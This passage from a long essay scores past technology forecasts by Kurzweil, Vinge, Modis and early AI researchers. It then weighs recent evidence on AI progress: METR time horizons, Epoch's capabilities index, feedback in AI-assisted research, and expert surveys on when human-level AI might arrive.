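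Most of the difference probably comes from vague wording and from who interpreted it. Armstrong told his volunteers to decide what "many" or "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil is more generous to himself, defending a prediction that people would commonly use translating telephones by pointing to phone apps released during 2009. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remarked that he seems to call a thing "common" once it is on sale. Some statements were too obscure for anyone to mark with confidence. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* quoted one about employment being increasingly concerned with workers' own learning, and asked what Kurzweil was talking about. In his defence, Kurzweil follows new products closely, and some volunteers may not have known that a device existed.

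Kurzweil's score also depends on how people divide the text into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives the forecast a score of 50% even though its only interesting part was wrong.

Stricter marking gives much lower scores. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several well-known futurists, found 7% of the predictions on a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions accurate. Armstrong and his co-authors considered 42% impressive for ten-year predictions that were often quite specific, but they found Kurzweil much worse at judging his own record than at forecasting.

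The predictions for 2019 did worse mainly because Kurzweil expected too much of virtual reality. He thought phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. All the volunteers who assessed these predictions judged them false. Two other predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, arguably came true a few months late, but this was luck, because it resulted from the pandemic, which his theory of technology did not predict.

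### Two predictions, each read two ways

One of Kurzweil's disputed predictions for 2009 was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. On a strict reading this was false, because hardly anyone wore a computer in an earring. Kurzweil marks it correct. He counts music players clipped to sleeves, computers in hearing aids and phones in shirt pockets, and mentions a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. By that standard the prediction is true, but it was nearly true when he made it, since people had worn watches with chips in them since the 1970s. Rennie found the same problem with Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010, because if smartphones and tablets count as disappearance, computers had already disappeared when he made the claim.

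Kurzweil made a precise forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. The fastest machine at the end of that year reached about 1.8 quadrillion on the standard test, so a strict judge would call the forecast false. The record was still only about 10.5 quadrillion at the end of 2011. A lenient judge would say the forecast came true three years late with IBM's Sequoia, which started work in 2012 and had a theoretical peak of 20 quadrillion.

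The forecast was eleven times too high, or equivalently, three years late. When a quantity grows this fast, a large error in its size amounts to a modest delay, which is an advantage of forecasting from exponential trends. But three years is 30% of a ten-year forecast, and the same proportional error over the forty years from 2005 to 2045 would put the singularity in 2057.

### The 2029 bet and Vinge's thirty years

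In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor (2002) argues in *Bet 1* that none will have done so by then. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a foundation of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002) published the rules that April in *A wager on the Turing test*.

The test is much harder than the short chats usually called Turing tests. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the main rules. Three judges each exchange text messages with the computer and three people for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as high as two of the three people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a real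 person took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This is good evidence that Kurzweil might win, but a judge with two hours can set traps that take longer than five minutes.

The bet was still open in September 2025, when the community forecast in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Kurzweil has already argued that he could lose and still be right. In a film he made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future was correct. He has a point, since many critics thought such a machine was centuries away, and someone who expected it in 2029 would have been much better prepared for 2033 than they were. But Kapor bet only on 2029, and there is little reason to set a deadline if the forecaster can extend it after losing.

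The thirty years that Vinge allowed for superhuman intelligence ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but was not generally more intelligent than people, so the forecast was wrong. His wider range, from 2005 to 2030, has held so far. Nothing superhuman in his sense arrived before 2005, and the later limit will fail only if nothing does by the end of 2030.

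Vinge said that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because design was too difficult to automate. This happened only in part. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in about 2004, but the cause was heat. Total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put more processors on each chip.

### Modis's S-curves

Modis's forecasts should be checked in the same way. He has judged his forecast of the next milestone himself, but his 2012 chapter contains several others, and government and industry figures are now available for most of them.

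| Modis's forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS levels off at 2.3% of US deaths in the late 1990s | About 2.2% in 1995, then a rapid fall | Right about the peak |
| US internet use has reached its ceiling at 72% of people | Above 90% | Wrong |
| EU internet use won't rise much above 67% | Above 90% | Wrong |
| Internet use elsewhere reaches a ceiling of 33% within ten years | About 70% in 2025 | Wrong |
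| Transistors per chip grow at most eightfold, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | About fifteenfold by 2024 | Wrong about the size, partly right about slowing |
| US economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, with no steady decline | Wrong so far |
| New versions of Windows replace old ones ever faster | Windows 10 lasted longer than Windows XP | Wrong |

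Modis's AIDS forecast was impressive and would have served health planners well. When he fitted his curve to data up to 1988, AIDS caused about 1% of American deaths. Other forecasts at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and some people feared for humanity's survival. His curve put the ceiling at 2.3% of deaths, and his later data, up to 1998, show deaths following the curve until 1995.

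Modis's explanation is less convincing. He credits society's "subconscious collective concern", but people also changed their behaviour deliberately, and the first drug against the virus came out in 1987. The curve didn't predict the fall after 1995, when much better drugs arrived. Modis describes that fall as a second, downward S-curve. The forecast probably succeeded because the data already covered more than 40% of the rise, close to the half that he and Debecker recommend in their study.

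Modis's internet forecast shows that a visible slowdown isn't enough to identify a ceiling. Growth in the United States had slowed, and Modis took the level of use it had reached for the ceiling. He gave cultural reasons why Europeans would end up using the internet less, among them that they owned fewer cars and had never gone to the moon. He expected Africa, China and India to come online in large numbers eventually, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users worldwide more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, largely because cheap smartphones didn't need the telephone lines and desktop computers that had limited growth before. The ceiling applied to an older way of getting online, and its replacement fits Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over when an old one runs into its limits.

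The fairest comparison of transistor counts is between chips of the same kind. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012. Its largest single piece of silicon in 2024 had 104 billion, which is 14.6 times as many, or nearly four doublings in twelve years. The count doubled about every three years instead of every two. Modis was right that growth would slow, but the count has already passed his limit of three doublings, a few years before he expected growth to end.

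His GDP forecast was also partly right. American growth since 2013 has been slower than the average of more than 3% a year in the second half of the twentieth century. But he predicted that growth would keep slowing from 2013, and from 2022 to 2024 it was slightly above its average since that year.

Modis expected the Windows series to end by the late 2020s, based on the shrinking lifetimes of its versions. Microsoft then released Windows 11 more than six years after Windows 10.

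Modis published one of his own failed forecasts. In a chart he drew in the 1980s, he projected that natural gas would gradually replace oil in the world's energy supply. When he added twenty years of new data, coal had kept a share that he had projected for gas. He concluded that coal's persistence put pressure on the energy system and that environmentalists would probably voice that pressure, though a simpler conclusion is that his forecast for coal was wrong.

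### Sixty years of promises

Chomsky made few checkable forecasts, but he commented on other people's. Truthdig quotes him as saying that for sixty years people had always said computers would do one thing or another "in six months". He started work at MIT in 1955, so he heard most of the famous predictions when they were made.

The closest match to "six months" dates from that same year. Four researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten people spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College studying how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one such problem. Other well-known forecasts allowed more time:

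- In 1950 Turing gave machines about fifty years to fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute test.
- In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave a computer ten years to become world chess champion.
- In 1965 Simon gave machines twenty years to be able to do any work a man can do.
- In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

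Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, so Chomsky's "six months" is an exaggeration. Experts' predictions varied about as much as non-experts' did, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates were still to come. If forecasters say "about twenty years" in every decade, the same forecast today is almost no evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

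This supports Chomsky's distrust of the forecasters, but not his belief that the machines are far off. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1968. It took until 1997, almost four times as long as they had predicted. Yet anyone who concluded from thirty years of failure that no computer would ever be champion would also have been wrong. Chomsky said it was "obvious in 1950" that a program could beat a grandmaster, given enough time and effort, but in 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and suggested that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities. Armstrong and his co-authors admire much of what Dreyfus wrote about the difficulties of language and context, but think he pushed his conclusions too far.

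A forecaster's good reputation doesn't tell us enough about a forecast of something nobody has done before. By 1955 the Dartmouth group had built computers and early programs, and its proposal was careful and well organised. Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. Any sensible rule for choosing whom to believe would have favoured the Dartmouth group, yet Dreyfus was much closer to the truth over the following decades.

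Chomsky's test, whether a machine can be as creative as a four-year-old, is too vague to score by the rule we applied to Kurzweil. Four-year-olds produce sentences they have never heard and make up stories, and language models have done both for years. Four-year-olds also invent games, and Chomsky didn't say which of these abilities he meant. He could therefore reject almost any machine, much as Kurzweil can count almost any computer carried in a pocket as one embedded in clothing.

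### What a record can show

A forecast is easy to score if the forecaster names an event and a date, defines the terms in advance, and lets someone else judge. The Kapor bet meets all these conditions. Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019) comes close. Brooks, a roboticist, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He scores them himself, as the *AI 2027* team did with theirs, but readers can compare his scores with the original wording.

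A percentage is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, and explains that Caplan gets it mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Almost anybody could score well by predicting that next year will resemble this one. Kurzweil took more risks than that, though fewer than his admirers suggest. They often cite his 1990 forecast that people would use portable computers to reach international networks. Rennie points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a state-run network, to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers.

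Both sides have argued from selected examples. Kurzweil was right to complain about critics who list a handful of failures, because seven wrong out of 108 would be an excellent record, but admirers who list a handful of successes make the same mistake. Armstrong avoided it by drawing ten of the 2009 predictions at random before he recruited volunteers. He judged five more or less true and four more or less false, and couldn't classify the last. His result took an hour or two of work and was close to what nine volunteers found with 172 predictions.

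Kurzweil's successes with consumer technology are weak evidence for his 2045 forecast, because many of them depend on one another. If chips keep getting smaller and cheaper, then laptops get lighter, music players lose their moving parts and phones replace cameras. These mostly reflect a single trend in computing, though he can count each as a separate success. Armstrong and his co-authors accept that trend as a good guide. They reject the wider law of accelerating returns, which also covers biological evolution, calling it a "literary device". They argue that an ice age, a plague or a different supply of coal could have moved the great turning points of history by centuries or more, which could hardly happen if a law fixed their timing.

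Kurzweil's record is mixed on the few predictions more closely related to the singularity. In his 1990 book he said that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people who kept up with it might never die. American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2011 and 79.0 in 2024. According to Luu, by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, which was then thirteen years away.

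## Measurements of AI systems and surveys of experts

Chips and gadgets are only indirect evidence about machine intelligence. Since 2025 researchers have published a series of direct measurements of AI systems. Both people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau have fitted curves to this series.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by Kwa and colleagues. The idea is to measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the current set of 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier:

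1. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure instead.
2. The AI system attempts the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. How long the system takes doesn't matter.
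3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t.

The original version of the curve is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable system has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α ÷ β. If t is in minutes and we use invented values of 4 for α and 0.5 for β, log₂(t) is 8 and the 50% horizon is 256 minutes. For 80% success the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is about 37 minutes. A system with a four-hour horizon at 50% success can therefore be quite unreliable on tasks that take a person one hour.

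| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | measured in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures are METR's estimates from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20%.

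METR's published doubling times range from 89 to 207 days, depending mostly on the period covered. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in February 2028 at the slower pace and in January 2027 at the faster one.

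METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and that the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or eight months of progress even at the fastest rate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the task set "nearly saturated". We therefore can't tell from the series whether growth has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

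Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and compared it with the time humans take. Difficulty mostly rises with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But the leading systems of 2023 and 2024 mostly had horizons in this range, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon by a large factor, and this may have exaggerated the growth of those years.

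The tasks also come almost entirely from software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation and looks at other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, though its data for many of them is less robust.

### Epoch's index and the choice of scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score for each system, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia explains that the index estimates each test's difficulty from systems that took several of the tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

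Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared straight, bent, exponential and hyperbolic trends on four measures, including this index and METR's horizon. It reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, and that METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The index scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Still, the index doesn't use data on how long tasks take humans, so the flat stretch in METR's tasks can't fully explain the speed-up.

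Since then the pace has been steady. The top score published by Epoch AI rose from 136.6 in September 2024 (OpenAI's o1-mini) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5), or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), or 14.9 points a year. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives a score of 166 for the system that OpenAI released in September 2026, which is also a rise of 14.9 points a year from GPT-5.

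A straight line on this index and an exponential on METR's graph can describe the same progress, because METR's graph is in hours and the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of hours. GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, and the time horizon doubled almost six times between the two models, so four points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling. A rise of 14 or 15 points a year would mean the horizon doubles about every 100 days, which is well within METR's range.

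Modis and Kurzweil argued about whether growth is exponential or logistic. The question has a clear answer for transistors or dollars, which people can count, but "ability" has no natural unit, so anybody can turn a straight line into an exponential by relabelling the axis. Only an abrupt break in the trend, such as the one Epoch AI reports for April 2024, would still show after any smooth relabelling. On Epoch's scale, neither a ceiling nor runaway growth is visible up to September 2026.

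The single score also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The gap between test scores and performance on the job may be larger. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra on 17 November and said it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried that successor and five other systems on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

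### Why test scores always flatten

Most AI tests give a percentage score, which can't exceed 100. If a system keeps improving, its score on any such test must eventually level off, even if its underlying ability grows faster than ever.

If every task on a test takes a person one hour, and each doubling of a system's time horizon doubles its odds of success, then the expected score is h ÷ (h + 60), where h is the horizon in minutes. In the table, the horizon quadruples each period, so its growth never slows.

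| Period | Time horizon | Test score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 seconds | 1.5% | |
| 2 | 3.75 minutes | 5.9% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 20% | 14.1 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 50% | 30 |
| 5 | 4 hours | 80% | 30 |
| 6 | 16 hours | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 7 | 64 hours | 98.5% | 4.4 |

The scores follow a logistic curve exactly, since an exponential h turns h ÷ (h + 60) into the logistic formula. Someone who saw only the third column could fit an S-curve perfectly, with a midpoint between periods 3 and 5, and wrongly conclude that progress was ending. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake around period 4, when a score that hardly moved for years rises by 30 points and looks like a breakthrough.

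A flattening test score therefore does not support Modis's ceiling. The time horizon avoids the problem in principle, since a task can be any length, but in practice METR runs out of long tasks, as it did with Mythos Preview.

### Bounded curves fitted to time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania made a version of Modis's argument with METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They note that METR had compared its exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and found that the exponential fitted much better. METR had also considered a logistic curve, but put its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading systems in the data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

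A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. OpenAI's o3, a leading system that spring, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling near four hours. The last system in the data came out on 19 November 2025. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which could do about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, as a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The curve was therefore already too low when the paper appeared. Alexander notes that the next system released after the analysis also departed from the curve, and he puts the paper first in a list of premature claims to have seen an S-curve.

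The team's fitting method explains some of this. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a system from 2023 as much weight as one from 2025. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so getting a four-minute horizon wrong by half adds almost nothing to the total error, and a handful of recent systems determine the result. Their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors. The logistic also has an extra parameter, the ceiling, which early data determine very poorly, a difficulty that Debecker and Modis measured in 1994.

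Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI system's ability as a product of two parts, the basic language model and "reasoning," in which the system works through a problem at length before it answers. Companies began to train reasoning explicitly in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the fit puts the midpoint for basic models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

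The mathematics resembles Kurzweil's series of S-curves but leads to the opposite conclusion. When two S-curves are both in their early stages, each grows exponentially, and their product grows at the sum of the two rates. After the first levels off, only the second contributes to growth, and growth stops when it levels off too. Continuing the trend would require a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes this, and say that only people who know the field can judge whether another breakthrough is likely.

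METR's tasks can't test the forecast, because the two curves diverge where the tasks stop giving usable measurements. Epoch's index provides a weak test. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was still on the old trend line, which is some evidence against a plateau that began in July, though two months is a very short time. The paper achieves its modest stated aim of showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, but the title of the conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, claims much more than the data support.

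As an alternative, Alexander suggests that people with no model use Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the trend from 2019, so he expects it to last another seven years, with a 22% chance, or 2 ÷ (7 + 2), that it ends within two. The same formula gives a 27% chance, or 7 ÷ (7 + 19), that the trend lasts from 2026 until 2045, which is little support for Kurzweil's forecast. These figures also depend on the starting date, which is debatable. Alexander says that we should count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch finds such a change in April 2024. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years is about one half, and the rule doesn't predict whether the trend would speed up or slow down.

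We can also apply Modis's rule of thumb to these data, though he never did so. He held that a trend with a serious impact on society has reached at least a tenth of its final size, and the largest factor he allowed in 2012 was 14. He dates AI's arrival as a milestone to 2023, when the best measured horizon was GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, so his rule would put the ceiling between 35 and 49 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that range in February 2025, and Mythos Preview's 16 hours is 274 times GPT-4's figure. Modis could reply that a time horizon isn't a population competing for a limited resource, and that Nguyen and Fithian have shown its multiples to be uneven. Both points are fair, but 274 far exceeds 14. These measurements seriously weaken the claim that a trend people have begun to notice must be near its end.

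A slowdown in the growth of computing power would be a better reason to expect slower progress than the shape of the curve so far. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon as depending on computing power and better algorithms. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. Since the horizon and computing power have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven. Growth would still be exponential, with no ceiling. The model assumes that AI systems don't themselves speed up the research.

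Kurzweil's law concerns computing power per dollar, but AI companies have increased their computing power largely by spending more, so he can take only limited credit for predicting the increase. Investors could stop funding that spending at any time, regardless of the price of computation.

### Are AI systems speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop, and a steady trend is not evidence that one has started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people, AI systems and automatic tests can form the loop together, as long as the improvements from one round increase the capacity to make the next. The loop needn't be a single program rewriting its own code. A company can hand over more and more of its research to AI systems without starting such a loop.

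Anthropic, which makes the Claude systems, has published the most specific figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used its own models to produce the ratings, which is reason for some caution. It also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

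Those two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. The whole would then take 74% as long, which is a speed-up of only 1.35 times. For the pace to double, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation is simplified, because Claude also helps people with the tasks they lead, and because a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time. But it shows how AI's share of the work can rise sharply while the rate of progress stays fairly ordinary.

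*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops directly by multiplying the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. In an invented example where the product is 0.4, an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the total never exceeds about 17%. If the product were 1.2, the same 10% would lead to 12%, then 14.4%, with each improvement larger than the last. The model is an economic version of Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission.

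They roughly estimate that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, because AI systems might become very good at improving scores on AI research tests without getting better at most valuable work. Hong's results at Epoch are consistent with that worry. A loop confined to such tests would improve scores but leave ordinary life mostly unchanged, unlike the singularity that Vinge or Kurzweil described.

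The evidence of 2026 mildly supports critics of the explosion, since the runaway hadn't begun. It does not support the view that machines would never take part in such research. The runaway depends on whether the product passes 1, so slow strengthening could end in a sudden change that nobody would have seen in the earlier data.

### What experts expect

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked a panel about artificial general intelligence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. FRI also asks "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. One way to qualify is to have ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by US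 intelligence.

Experts and superforecasters estimated when most of the panel would agree that machines outperformed even very good professionals, at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if it does happen by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

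People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% only after 2050. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, 2029, is ten years before the experts' conditional estimate reaches 25%.

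AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly, found that their forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were not forecasting from a worked-out model. The date for tasks was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2042 in responses collected in December 2024.

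A median that moves by 13 years in a single year can't be a precise guide to the 2040s. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, is that specialists in one type of algorithm aren't necessarily good at judging trends across the whole field. It concludes from the surveys only that by 2023 many researchers considered such machines a realistic possibility in the near term, while many others remained sceptical. It also reports that the researchers gave an intelligence explosion about a 50% chance once machines could do all tasks. That weakens the charge that the whole idea is science fiction, since the people who build these systems don't treat it that way, though they could all be making the same mistake.

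Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A METR staff member who works with the measurements every day found that forecasts made in January 2026 already seemed much too cautious a few weeks later.

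Moving forecast dates earlier to correct for this seems reasonable for tests and software tasks. The panel's median expert expects a system to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The superforecasters say 2028, which looks more likely given how quickly the length of task that systems can complete has grown. The correction is much less secure for a date like 2050, because forecasters can underestimate how fast test scores rise and also overestimate how much the world will change as a result. The generation of Simon and Minsky made the second mistake, and Hong's six systems are a current example of the gap between test scores and their effects on the world.

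The tests and surveys don't address Chomsky's complaint about insight. METR's scorer checks whether a system has completed a task, and completing a task doesn't explain how thinking works.

Hofstadter's objection applies to the surveys as much as to the books he criticised. A panel's median date blends measured trends, guesses about bottlenecks and each member's hopes or fears, and a reader who sees only "2050" can't separate them. METR's original paper was easier to check because it separated its measurement of how the horizon had grown since 2019 from its extrapolation that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.
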